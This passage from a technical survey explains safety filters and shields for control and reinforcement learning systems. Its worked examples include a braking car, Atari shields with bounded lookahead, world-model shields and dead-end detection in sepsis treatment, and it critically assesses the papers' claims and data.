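Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The inequality lets *h* fall quickly deep inside the safe set, but the maximum allowed rate of fall shrinks to zero as *h* approaches zero. Under some smoothness conditions, a controller that always obeys the inequality therefore keeps the system inside the set.

For the car, take $h = d - v^2/16$ and α(*h*) = γ*h*, where γ is a constant that the designer chooses. If *u* is the car's acceleration, the inequality becomes

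$$u \le \frac{8\gamma h}{v} - 8$$

With γ = 1 per second, a car travelling at 20 m/s may hold its speed until it is 45 m from the wall. If it is still travelling at 20 m/s at 35 m, it must brake at 4 m/s² or more, and at 25 m it must brake at the full 8 m/s². With γ = 10, the filter does not intervene until the car is 27 m from the wall, and it is almost as abrupt as the switch.

The filter chooses the permitted action closest to the one proposed. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) formulates this choice as a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly enough to run at every decision. Small corrections matter especially when the agent is a person. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a filter for racing drivers that changes their actions as little as possible, without needing an explicit model of their intentions.

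Finding *h* is the hard part. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a tutorial on both methods, that no recipe works for every system and that many valid barrier functions describe a smaller safe set than necessary. The reachability value *V* is itself a valid barrier function where it is smooth enough, but using it requires computing *V*.

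A popular shortcut can count unsafe states as safe. It builds the barrier from the distance to the obstacle and how fast that distance is changing, and assumes that the controls have no limits. Wang, Cohen and colleagues tried it on a simulated car on a race track and found that it labeled many states safe even though the car could not stay on the track from them. With the setting they used, the same method would allow the braking car to travel at 20 m/s only 10 m from the wall. To stay within the supposed safe set, the car would then have to brake at 40 m/s², five times its maximum braking.

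### A backup that must always remain available

A safety filter has to replace the actions it refuses, and Hsu and colleagues argue that every such filter can be viewed as relying on a fallback policy. In model predictive shielding, this policy is an explicit backup controller. The filter simulates each proposed action followed by the backup controller, and allows the action only if the backup would then bring the system safely to a state where it can remain, such as a standstill.

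At 28 m from the wall, the filter allows "keep speed", because the car could still brake from 26 m and stop with 1 m to spare. At 26 m, the filter rejects "keep speed", and the car brakes instead. The filter's simulation one step earlier showed that braking from 26 m works. If a working backup exists at the start and the model is correct, one will exist at every later step.

This approach avoids computing the whole safe set. *Applied Safety Critical Control*, a Caltech thesis, shows that with a suitable backup, a simulation over a finite period gives all the information needed to enforce safety. The filter in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) stores a sequence of actions, which for many robots is a gradual deceleration. When the filter overrides the agent, it carries out the first action in the sequence and keeps the rest for the next step.

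A weak backup makes the filter too cautious. If the car's backup brakes at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop, so the filter blocks "keep speed" at distances under 52 m, although full braking would work from much closer. Even with the same backup, some filter designs leave the agent more freedom than others. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs by the states in which each leaves the agent's action unchanged.

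A backup can't always stop the car. The race-track car has a minimum speed of 0.1 m/s, so Wang, Cohen and colleagues gave it a backup that slows it to near that speed while steering away from the edge. A safe backup can also keep a car from doing its task. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to merge onto a moderately busy highway.

### The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues

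All these filters need a model of how the system moves. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) asked how much safety an agent could get from a model that predicts only one step ahead. They wanted a reinforcement learning agent that never violates a constraint, even during training, for uses such as cooling a data centre or controlling a robot.

Their "safety layer" tracks a measured quantity *c*, such as a temperature, that must stay below a limit *C*. From recorded data, a small neural network learns a vector *g(s)*, which describes how strongly each part of the action *a* affects that quantity in state *s*. The prediction for the next step is

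$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a$$

If the prediction is within the limit, the layer leaves the action alone. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that brings the prediction back to the limit:

$$a^* = a - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a - C}{g(s)^{\top} g(s)}\right\}$$

This formula assumes that at most one constraint needs correcting at a time. It takes three lines of code and almost no computing time.

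The researchers tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent had to keep a ball near a moving target, in one dimension or three, without letting it leave a region one unit wide. In the other two, the agent steered a spaceship to a target, either between two parallel walls or inside a diamond-shaped arena. They trained the prediction model on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task and repeated each experiment with 10 random seeds. With the safety layer, the agents never violated a constraint in any run.

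For comparison, the researchers penalised agents without the layer for coming close to a boundary, and tried six widths for the penalty zone. With every width, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation. Agents with the layer also learned faster, because a violation ended the episode and they had none. In the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the layer learned to reach the target reliably.

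The spaceship's inertia should be a problem for a one-step check, because one step of the agent's thrust barely changes the ship's next position. The braking car has the same problem. Full braking for 0.1 s puts it only 4 cm behind where it would have been at constant speed. A 10 cm difference in that time would require braking at 20 m/s².

Dalal and colleagues dealt with inertia by moving the limits inwards. The layer started correcting the ball's movement once it left the range from 0.1 to 0.9, although the true boundaries were at 0 and 1. In the spaceship tasks, where the corridor had a width of 1, it enforced a gap of 0.05 from the walls. This gave the agent a few steps to turn away.

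A one-step prediction is sufficient here because of the margin, which doesn't depend on speed. The margin works if it covers the stopping distance at the highest speed the agent reaches, as it evidently did in these tasks. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their goal may be unattainable in an arbitrary decision process, where actions can have long-term effects, and they limit their claim to physical systems in which adjusting one action or a few is enough.

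### Too many variables for a grid

Reachability needs no fixed margin, but the amount of computation grows steeply with the number of state variables. The car facing a wall has two, distance and speed. The race-track car has five: two for position, and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. Wang, Cohen and colleagues computed its safe set on a grid of 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 points, or about 159 million. A sixth variable with 72 possible values would raise that to more than 11 billion.

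They put the practical limit at about six variables, as do Hsu and colleagues. A drone in free flight has twelve, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. With only 20 values per variable, its grid would have about 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> points.

Learned filters replace the grid with a neural network. One method, DeepReach, trains the network to satisfy the reachability equation at randomly sampled states. For the race-track car, each training step used 16,000 sampled states to check the equation and 4,000 to check its starting condition. Another approach learns how safe each state is under a fixed backup controller, which here followed the centre line of the track. After an hour of training, Wang, Cohen and colleagues used the result to filter an unsafe controller. A third approach uses reinforcement learning, which requires a simulator or a real system to try actions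 on but no equations of motion.

The reinforcement learning version brings back a problem from the Atari experiments, because it discounts the future to make learning stable. Its safety value follows the rule

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\, l(x) + \gamma \min\left\{\, l(x),\ \max_{u} V(f(x,u)) \right\}$$

where γ is now the discount factor. Consider the braking car at 20 m/s, 24 m from the wall. It can't stop in time, and its true safety value is −1. With γ = 0.99, the rule gives about +1.1, because the comfortable margin the car has now outweighs part of the crash two seconds later. The edge of the supposed safe set moves from 25 m to about 23 m, so a filter using these values could let the car hit the wall at nearly 6 m/s. With γ = 0.999, the error shrinks to about 20 cm. Wang, Cohen and colleagues note that the correct safe set is recovered as γ approaches 1.

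Even without discounting, a network only approximates the safe set, and an error near the set's edge can cause a dead-end state to be classified as permitted. Hsu and colleagues say that data-driven methods tend to lack well-understood guarantees and can fail unpredictably. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) tries to provide such guarantees for sets that DeepReach learns.

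### Wrong models and other drivers

A correct calculation guarantees that the car will stop in time only if its assumptions hold. Suppose the filter assumes braking of 8 m/s², but the road is wet and the car manages only 5 m/s². The filter may let the car keep its speed until it is 25 m from the wall, when it needs 40 m to stop. The car then hits the wall at about 12 m/s, which is still much better than 19 m/s.

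Small errors may do less harm. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system still stays within a relaxed version of its safe set. This may be enough if the designer has left some room between the safe set and the actual failures. The filter also needs information about the system's current state. The requirements in *Physical AI* (2026) include up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds and a fallback for when the filter's optimisation fails.

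Other people's behaviour is harder to model than brakes. Suppose the wall is replaced by another car travelling ahead at the same 20 m/s. If the filter assumes that this car can brake no harder than 8 m/s², a gap of 2 m covers the 0.1 s delay. If the car might hit something and stop dead, the gap has to be 27 m. The equations of motion are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about the car in front. Hsu and colleagues therefore treat a safety guarantee as tied to a stated set of operating conditions, including how nearby agents behave.

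A robot that assumes everyone around it will move in the worst possible way may be unable to do its job. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues write in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that in a crowd, so many states could lead to an unavoidable collision that the robot has to stop and wait too often. They instead estimate the probability of a collision from each state and let the robot proceed if that probability is acceptably low. The robot can then move through the crowd, but without a guarantee that it will avoid a collision.

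## Atari shields that look several steps ahead

The rules of an Atari game are written in its machine code, so there is no simple formula like the one for a car's stopping distance. But researchers run these games on an emulator, a program that imitates the old console. A shield can use the emulator to try out an action and what might follow before the agent acts.

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) built a shield of this kind for agents that were already trained. It needs only the emulator and a test for whether a given state is unsafe, whereas the human-trained Blocker learns from examples of catastrophic actions.

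### Trying every continuation up to a bound

The shield has a fixed lookahead horizon of *H* steps. At each decision it works as follows:

1. It lets the agent play on in the emulator for *H* steps. If nothing unsafe happens, the agent's action goes through.
2. If something unsafe happens, the shield rolls the emulator back and tries other sequences of actions.
3. It discards every action that has no safe continuation of *H* steps, and takes the remaining action that the agent scores highest.
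4. If no action remains, the agent's original choice goes through.

The first step saves a lot of computing because the agent's own plan is safe for the next few steps in most states, so the shield doesn't have to search.

The paper's introduction describes a stricter rule than its formal definition. Under the stricter rule, every continuation of an action must be safe, so the shield would block any action that could lead to danger within *H* steps, even if the agent could easily avoid it. The formal definition requires only one safe continuation, as does the lookahead check on the raft. One is enough here because the games are deterministic once they have started, so a sequence that was safe in the emulator will also be safe in the real game.

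### What trained agents got wrong

To test the shield, the researchers wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games. Each property defines unsafe states by the number of lives left, the score or the colours of particular pixels. Some properties are easy to satisfy, such as not letting the gun overheat in the shooting game Assault. Others require nearly perfect play, such as scoring a strike with every throw in Bowling.

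Agents trained with five well-known methods (A3C, Ape-X, DQN, IQN and Rainbow) first played without a shield, each from 30 slightly different starting positions. An agent counted as satisfying a property only if all 30 runs were safe. Every agent violated 24 of the 43 properties, and only 4 were satisfied by all of the agents.

Three of those four were properties that an agent must satisfy to reach even 10% of a human's score. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer, with a correlation of 0.69, but training for reward seems to have taught safety mainly where the score depended on it. All the agents overheated the gun in Assault, although they only had to pause firing to avoid this.

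### Shallow properties and the bowling ball

Giacobbe and colleagues call a property shallow if, whenever an unsafe state occurs, a safe strategy still existed from some state at most 10 frames earlier. Overheating in Assault is shallow because the agent can prevent it by not firing in the last frame beforehand. Stepping off the court in the basketball game Double Dunk is also shallow, since the player can stay in bounds by moving the other way a few frames earlier.

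A shield with a bound of 3 steps fixed all the violated properties that the researchers considered simple. With a bound of 5 steps, the shield made the DQN and IQN agents satisfy the shallow properties in every run, without further training. It also fixed some harder properties that the agents had already satisfied in most runs.

The shield made no difference for many other properties. With the bound of 5, 26 properties for the DQN agent and 21 for the IQN agent had no safe runs, with or without the shield. Giacobbe and colleagues don't separate the failures caused by delay from those caused by the difficulty of the game, but they give one clear case of delay. In Bowling, one property requires each throw to hit at least one pin, and a miss comes hundreds of frames after the throw that caused it.

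As on the raft, a five-step search allows the bad throw and detects the miss only when it is too late to prevent. Extending the search to 50 or 100 steps would not help if the ball took 101 steps to pass the pins.

### How far ahead is far enough

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* measures this effect in two tasks, crossroads and gravity. In crossroads, the agent chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but carries a deferred risk of slipping into an unsafe state. In gravity, the agent collects rewards at checkpoints around a gravity well that may drag it in, more strongly the closer it gets. The shield blocks an action if the risk within the shield's horizon exceeds 5% and a safer action exists.

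| Lookahead horizon | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 40.1% | 9.57 | 99.2% | 30.35 |
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In the crossroads task, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead did no better than no shield, while one that looked 100 steps ahead removed the danger completely. In the gravity task, the delay before harm varies, so each extension of the horizon prevented more harm. Longer horizons also reduced reward, because the later checkpoints are riskier and the shield keeps the agent away from them. In each of the other three tasks, the share of unsafe episodes differed by less than two percentage points between the shortest and longest horizons.

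So a designer has to know roughly how long the delay is before choosing a horizon, and good results on short-delay hazards don't show whether the shield will work on long-delay ones.

### The cost of searching further

An Atari agent has up to 18 actions at each decision. The number of sequences over five decisions is

$$18^5 = 1{,}889{,}568$$

and over a hundred decisions it is about 3.4 × 10<sup>125</sup>. An emulator that could test a million sequences per second would need two seconds for five decisions, 41 days for ten and more than 200,000 years for fifteen. If each decision lasts four frames, as is common in Atari experiments, a hundred decisions cover 400 frames, which is about the scale of the Bowling problem.

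The shield usually finds a safe sequence long before it has tried them all. But to refuse an action, it must show that every continuation fails, so the search is slowest when the shield is needed. Merging sequences that lead to the same position would help, perhaps a lot in a game like Bowling, where most actions do nothing while the ball rolls. Still, Giacobbe and colleagues found that the computation grew exponentially with the number of steps the shield looks ahead.

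The shield in the crossroads experiment could look 200 steps ahead because it works through states instead of sequences. For every state, it calculates the best chance of staying safe for one step, uses those numbers to calculate the best chance for two steps, and so on. The gravity task has 2,000 states, so this takes 200 passes over a short table. An Atari console has 128 bytes of memory, which can hold about 10<sup>308</sup> different contents. Only a tiny fraction of them ever occur in a game, but even those are too many to list.

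### Simulated futures in a world model

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the emulator with a learned world model and the exhaustive search with sampling. To illustrate the problem of looking too few steps ahead, they describe a robot on a grid with two vats of acid. The robot looks two squares ahead, which is enough to avoid the vat on the left. But the vat on the right is at the end of a conveyor belt, and by the time the robot is within two squares of it, the robot is already on the belt and can't get off.

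The shield uses a world model called DreamerV3. When the agent proposes an action, the shield samples 512 possible futures of 15 steps each, with the agent's own policy choosing every action after the first. That makes 7,680 simulated steps, whereas an exhaustive search over 15 decisions would cover about 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> sequences.

This shield is less demanding than the emulator-based one mainly because it solves an easier problem. The emulator-based shield checks whether any safe continuation exists, while this one predicts what will probably happen if the agent carries on as usual. It may therefore block an action even when a more careful agent could still avoid harm after taking it. This caution is useful because the backup policy that then takes over can only help while harm is still avoidable.

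The world model's errors build up, so simulating many more than 15 steps would not work well. Instead, the shield uses two neural networks, called safety critics, to estimate the danger beyond the last simulated step. The critics learn the expected penalty for future violations from each state, and the shield uses the lower of their two estimates to avoid needless alarms. With the critics, Goodall and Belardinelli set the horizon to 30 steps, or about two seconds of play.

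On the conveyor belt, a critic first learns that the last square leads to acid, then that the square before it leads to that dangerous square, and so on back to the start of the belt. In an earlier version of the work, *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), the same researchers point out that the robot can then avoid the belt without looking more than two squares ahead. The reachability calculation for the braking car also works backwards from danger, but it uses equations, whereas the critic learns from experience, so the agent has to fall into acid first. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that there are few guarantees early in training, when every component is still untrained.

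The shield allows an action if at least 99% of the sampled futures are safe, so at most 5 of the 512 may fail. A future fails if its discounted cost reaches that of a violation that is certain to happen 30 steps away. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in the earlier version, this threshold is 97% of the full cost of a violation, so a future would still pass if a critic estimated a 50% chance of a later violation. The critics therefore extend the horizon mainly for harm that they predict with near certainty, such as the acid at the end of the belt.

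Goodall and Belardinelli trained agents on five Atari games, using safety properties from the 2021 study, and counted violations over 10 million steps of training:

| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, with shield | Change | Best score, no shield | Best score, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | −33% | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | −92% | 24 | 24 |
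| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | −21% | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | −97% | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | −45% | 4,860 | 145,550 |

Violations fell in every game, and the best score rose sharply in two of them. Goodall and Belardinelli think this is because safety and reward happened to be aligned in these games, and they warn that they may not always be. In Enduro, a racing game where the agent must not crash, two ordinary agents without a world model or a shield had fewer violations than the shielded one (129,012 and 108,000). The researchers couldn't explain this.

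These figures come from one training run per agent, so some of the differences may be luck. They also don't show how much the critics contributed, since none of the agents in the comparison simulated 15 steps without critics. The shielded Assault agent still committed a violation about once every 800 steps, so a shield like this reduces how often accidents happen but can't be relied on to prevent a catastrophe that takes only one violation.

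The method has a formal guarantee, but only under demanding conditions. For a 30-step horizon and the error allowance of 0.09 that Goodall and Belardinelli chose, the model's predicted probabilities for the next state must be within 0.09/30 = 0.003 of the true ones, in every state. The researchers have no way to check this for an Atari game.

### Exact shields and the winning states of a game

The original shields for reinforcement learning have no horizon. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats safety as a game between the agent and its environment. In each round, the environment chooses any event that a model allows, and the agent chooses an action. The winning states are those from which the agent can always avoid unsafe states, whatever the environment does, so they are the safe set for a worst-case environment. *Compositional Shielding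 and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) calls any attempt to ensure safety from the other states hopeless.

A program finds the winning states by working backwards from the unsafe ones, as in the reachability calculation for the braking car, and removing states until there are no more to remove. With a finite number of states, the process must stop, and the result covers delays of any length. The shield allows exactly those actions that lead to a winning state whatever the environment does. It can give the agent a list of these actions before each decision or correct the agent's choice afterwards.

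Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and must learn to save energy without letting the tank overflow or run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

Suppose the agent opens the valve at 94 litres. In the worst case, the tank holds 96 litres after one second and 98 after two. A one-step blocker allows both steps. In the third second, leaving the valve open could fill the tank to 100 litres, and closing it would break the three-second rule, so every option is unsafe. The exact shield blocks the triggering action, opening the valve, at any level above 93 litres, because 93 plus three seconds at 2 litres per second is 99. It also makes sure the valve opens in time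 when the tank is nearly empty.

The shield's 93-litre figure follows from the safety rules and a rough model of the tank, which together make a game of only 602 states, so nobody had to specify it by hand. The model leaves out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, since the agent can learn that safely by trial and error. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could lead to a violation that no later action could rule out.

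As with the braking car, the guarantee holds only if the model, however coarse, includes everything that could happen. A water tank is simple enough to model this way. Giacobbe and colleagues consider such models hard to construct automatically for Atari games, so they searched the emulator instead.

### Shields with less to specify

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to make the model easier to obtain, with a tool that generates it automatically for gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. One function call turns the world's program into a formal model, and the tool then calculates the risk of every action in every state over an unlimited number of future steps. In an example with a slippery cliff above lava, the user only has to choose an acceptable risk, such as 1% or 0.1%, and the shield turns this into a minimum distance from the lava.

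The shield from the crossroads experiment needs even less information in advance. Its designers specify which states can follow each action, and the shield estimates the probabilities while the agent trains. At first it has no data and treats nearly everything as dangerous. If the agent took only the actions the shield allowed, it might never reach the states that would correct those estimates. So in a random 5% of steps, the agent chooses from all the actions, including those the shield would block. This exposes the agent to some unprotected risk during training in order to make the shield more accurate later.

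Lookahead can also help a shield choose among actions already identified as safe. Many shields replace an unsafe action with a random safe one or a fixed fallback, which may be a poor move. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) instead simulates safe futures to choose the best replacement. In its gridworlds, even a short horizon could be enough to find the best path. A horizon that is too short reduces this shield's performance somewhat, but its safety guarantee still holds.

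Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, do without a model of the environment's behaviour. They start from a one-step shield that uses logical rules to calculate how likely the next action is to be safe. To account for later harm, they judge whole stretches of behaviour, called options, such as "drive to the next intersection on the left". The probability that option *o* is safe from state *s* is

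$$P(\text{safe} \mid s, o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(\text{safe} \mid s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where *T* is the number of steps that the option takes, and the average is over the ways it might unfold. An option of ten steps, each 99% safe, comes out at about 90%. A safety critic learns these values from experience, and the shield makes the agent less likely to choose an option the lower its value is.

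One test has a built-in delay. An agent moves around a small city grid, and at each step there is a 30% chance that inertia makes it repeat its previous move. Suppose it is heading towards a pedestrian two squares away. The one-step shield allows the move because the next square is empty. The agent is now next to the pedestrian, and although the shield makes it stop, it has a 30% chance of sliding into them. Over ten training runs, the option shield reduced violations by 75% compared with the one-step shield when the critic learned during training, and by 98% when the critic learned beforehand from separately collected data. Both kinds of agent learned to reach the goal almost optimally.

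On a larger map, the agents with the one-step shield also had few violations, but they never learned to reach the goal. Agents with the option shield did learn to reach it, with 87% fewer violations than an unshielded agent using the same options, even when the shield's critic had to learn during training.

Ascari and colleagues supplied the options by hand, and their choice also limits how far ahead the safety value reaches. The value covers an option only until it ends, so an option that brings the agent safely to an intersection gets a high value even if every road out of that intersection is dangerous.

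## Sepsis treatment and dead-ends learned from recorded outcomes

The methods described so far all needed either a model of the environment or an agent that could practise in it. In a hospital, nobody can write equations that describe a patient, and doctors can't try dangerous treatments to see what happens. But they do have records of past patients, including many who died.

Fatemi and colleagues used such records to look for dead-ends in the treatment of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. They considered two treatments, intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Treatment can itself contribute to a patient's decline.

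Offline reinforcement learning learns from a fixed set of records. Most such work on sepsis looks for the best treatment, which requires knowing how the alternatives would have turned out. Fatemi and colleagues instead looked for treatments to avoid, which may only require knowing which treatments usually ended badly in similar patients.

### Carrying a death back to an early treatment

The learning algorithm receives a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 at every other step, including recovery. It estimates $Q_D(s,a)$, the expected total reward after treatment *a* in state *s* if every later treatment is the best available:

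$$Q_D(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[\, r(s') + \max_{a'} Q_D(s',a') \right]$$

Here $r(s')$ is −1 if the next state *s′* is death, and the second term is 0 once the patient has died or recovered. A patient can die only once, so the total for a hospital stay is either −1 or 0, and its average is minus the probability of death. Because the formula assumes the best later treatments, $-Q_D$ is the minimum catastrophe probability.

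This works only without discounting, which would make a distant death count for less than a near one.

An invented example shows how the update works. A patient receives either a heavy or a light dose of fluid. After the heavy dose, 80% of patients enter state A, in which they still look stable, and the rest recover. After the light dose, 10% enter A. Every treatment in A leads to state B, and every treatment in B leads to death. The algorithm starts with zeros and applies the formula repeatedly:

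| Treatment | Start | First update | Second update | Third update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any treatment in B | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Any treatment in A | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Heavy dose at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Light dose at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

Like a one-step blocker, a classifier of immediate outcomes would label both doses harmless and flag only the treatments in B, when it is too late.

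A classifier trained on whether patients eventually died would detect the danger of the heavy dose, but it would also count deaths caused by later mistakes against early treatments. If one treatment in B did save patients, and doctors gave it half the time, the classifier would estimate the risk of death in A at 50%. The formula would give 0, because the deaths were still avoidable.

### The security condition

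Fatemi and colleagues turn these values into a rule for choosing treatments. If a treatment has a probability of at least λ of leading to immediate death or a dead-end, a secure policy chooses it with a probability of at most 1 − λ. They prove that any policy π meets this condition if

$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

The bound holds because the minimum catastrophe probability includes the chances of immediate death and of entering a dead-end. It is therefore at least λ, so $1 + Q_D$ is at most 1 − λ. In the example, the policy may choose the heavy dose at most 20% of the time.

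If a treatment has a 50% chance of leading to a dead-end, the condition still allows a policy to choose it half the time. That decision could then carry a 25% risk, even if a harmless alternative exists. The condition bans a treatment completely only if disaster is certain. It would ban every treatment in a dead-end state, which no policy can obey.

Errors in the learned values weaken the guarantee. If the algorithm gives dead-ends a value of −0.9 instead of −1, a policy could choose a treatment that is certain to be fatal up to 10% of the time. But a dead-end leads only to death or to other dead-ends, so the algorithm can learn its value without first learning the values of all other states. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that avoiding dead-ends can be an exponentially smaller problem than finding the best treatments.

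Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare*, written for general readers, claims that the method provably needs exponentially less data than standard ones. That is broader than the paper's argument, which covers a table with a separate entry for every state and treatment, all starting at −1. The hospital system used neural networks instead of a table.

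### A second estimate, and Life-Gate

A second network estimates $Q_R(s,a)$, the best achievable chance of recovery, and is trained with a reward of +1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. The system raises a flag only if $Q_D$ and $Q_R$ both fall below their thresholds.

The second network would be redundant if the values were exact, because when every patient either dies or recovers, the best chance of recovery is 1 minus the lowest chance of death. Since the values are learned, the second network can catch some of the first network's errors. However, both networks learn from the same records and the same description of each patient, so they can also both be wrong about the same patient.

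In the toy task Life-Gate, the agent observes only its position on a grid, and in the dead-end zone it drifts one square towards the death gate with 70% probability at each step. Fatemi and colleagues stopped training before the values had fully converged, but thresholds of −0.7 for the death value and 0.7 for the recovery value still separated most dead-ends from other squares. The thresholds missed some dead-ends in the top row. A looser death threshold of −0.2 could serve as an early warning while the agent can still escape.

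Life-Gate also shows that states the agent never experiences keep their starting values. The agent can't enter the grid's walls, so their values stayed at 0, which would normally mean no risk of death.

The same could happen if no patient in the records received a particular dose in state B. The dose's value would stay at 0, and because the formula assumes the best available treatment, that one untested dose would make A and the heavy dose look safe too, hiding the dead-end. Starting every value at −1 would instead make every untested option look fatal. A neural network extrapolates from similar cases, and its estimates may be wrong in either direction.

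### The hospital data

The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Fatemi and colleagues selected 19,611 patients with presumed sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and described the patient at each step with 44 variables, such as heart rate and blood test results. They combined five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressors to get 25 possible treatments.

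It is hard to predict how a patient's condition will change from one set of measurements. So the researchers first trained a network to compress the history of measurements and treatments into 64 numbers and predict the next measurements from them. These numbers served as the patient's state. The researchers used three-quarters of the patients for training and a fifth for testing.

The researchers used the median value of the 25 treatments to decide whether a state was a dead-end, because the highest value might be a bad estimate. This is sensible with so little data, but it means the test can flag a patient for whom up to 12 of the 25 treatments look safe, whereas in a true dead-end no treatment can save the patient.

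The thresholds for a "red flag" were −0.25 and 0.75, so a treatment could be red-flagged if its estimated minimum risk of death was 25%. A looser "yellow flag" used −0.15 and 0.85. Fatemi and colleagues warn against reading red flags as mathematical dead-ends.

### What the 12% figure means

Fatemi and colleagues report that 12% of treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. The figure comes from a count of red flags in the test data:

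| Hours before the last record | Treatments flagged, patients who died | Treatments flagged, survivors | States flagged, patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% |
| 12 | 12.8% | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 0.6% | 17.8% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% |

The flags clearly help predict who will die. At 24 hours, a treatment given to a patient who later died was about 20 times as likely to receive a red flag as one given to a survivor. But survivors far outnumbered patients who died, so if all 2,660 survivors and 282 nonsurvivors in the test group had records that long, about 16 flags would be for survivors and 34 for patients who died.

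The flags do not show that the treatments did harm, since a treatment's value is also low when the patient is so ill that every treatment has a low value. At 24 hours, the system flagged 12.2% of treatments and 10.6% of states among patients who died. Many of the flagged treatments were therefore probably given to patients for whom most alternatives looked just as dangerous.

To show that a treatment reduced the chance of survival, the researchers would have to compare it with the patient's other options. They did find a gap between the estimated values of the treatments given and the five highest estimates among the 25 options. But some gap would appear even if all the treatments were equally good, because the highest of several noisy estimates are usually those with the most favourable errors. *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare* is more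 careful on this point, saying that the treatments "could be detrimental".

Fatemi and colleagues also chose the thresholds from histograms of the test data, so the error rates might be higher for new patients.

### Did the warning come before the doctors acted?

The other main claim is that the estimated values showed deterioration 4 to 8 hours before the observed clinical interventions. The evidence comes from 151 test patients who had at least 24 hours of records before their first red or yellow flag and 16 hours after it. Of these patients, 74 died. The researchers aligned the records by the time of the first flag and averaged the measurements across patients.

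The averages don't match the claim. The values began to fall 4 to 8 hours before the first flag, and doses of fluid and vasopressors rose sharply at the same time. So doctors were already stepping up treatment hours before the flag.

Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment may have helped push patients into dead-ends. It is at least as plausible that doctors noticed the decline and changed treatment in response. The network may even have learned from their response, because each patient's state includes the most recent treatment, and a sudden increase in vasopressors is a sign that a doctor is worried, whatever the drug's effect.

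The researchers reply that, before the turning point, the patients who died and those who survived had very similar values and similar scores for organ failure. They take this to rule out the explanation that the two groups were different from the start. But similar averages can't rule out differences that the records missed. The researchers suggest adding the illnesses patients had before intensive care, which the 44 variables leave out.

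### Sicker patients receive stronger treatment

This problem, which statisticians call confounding, can make a useless drug look deadly. Suppose there are 100 severe cases and 100 mild ones, which the records can't tell apart but the doctors can. Half of the severe cases and 5% of the mild ones will die whatever anyone does. The doctors give a strong dose to 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones:

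| Dose | Severe cases | Mild cases | Expected deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80 | 20 | 41 | 41% |
| Weak | 20 | 80 | 14 | 14% |

The strong dose appears to triple the risk of death, although it has no effect in this example. Adding more patients would not help, because the data would still lack the reason each patient received the dose. The proof that $-Q_D$ is the minimum catastrophe probability assumes that the state contains everything relevant, so it doesn't apply here.

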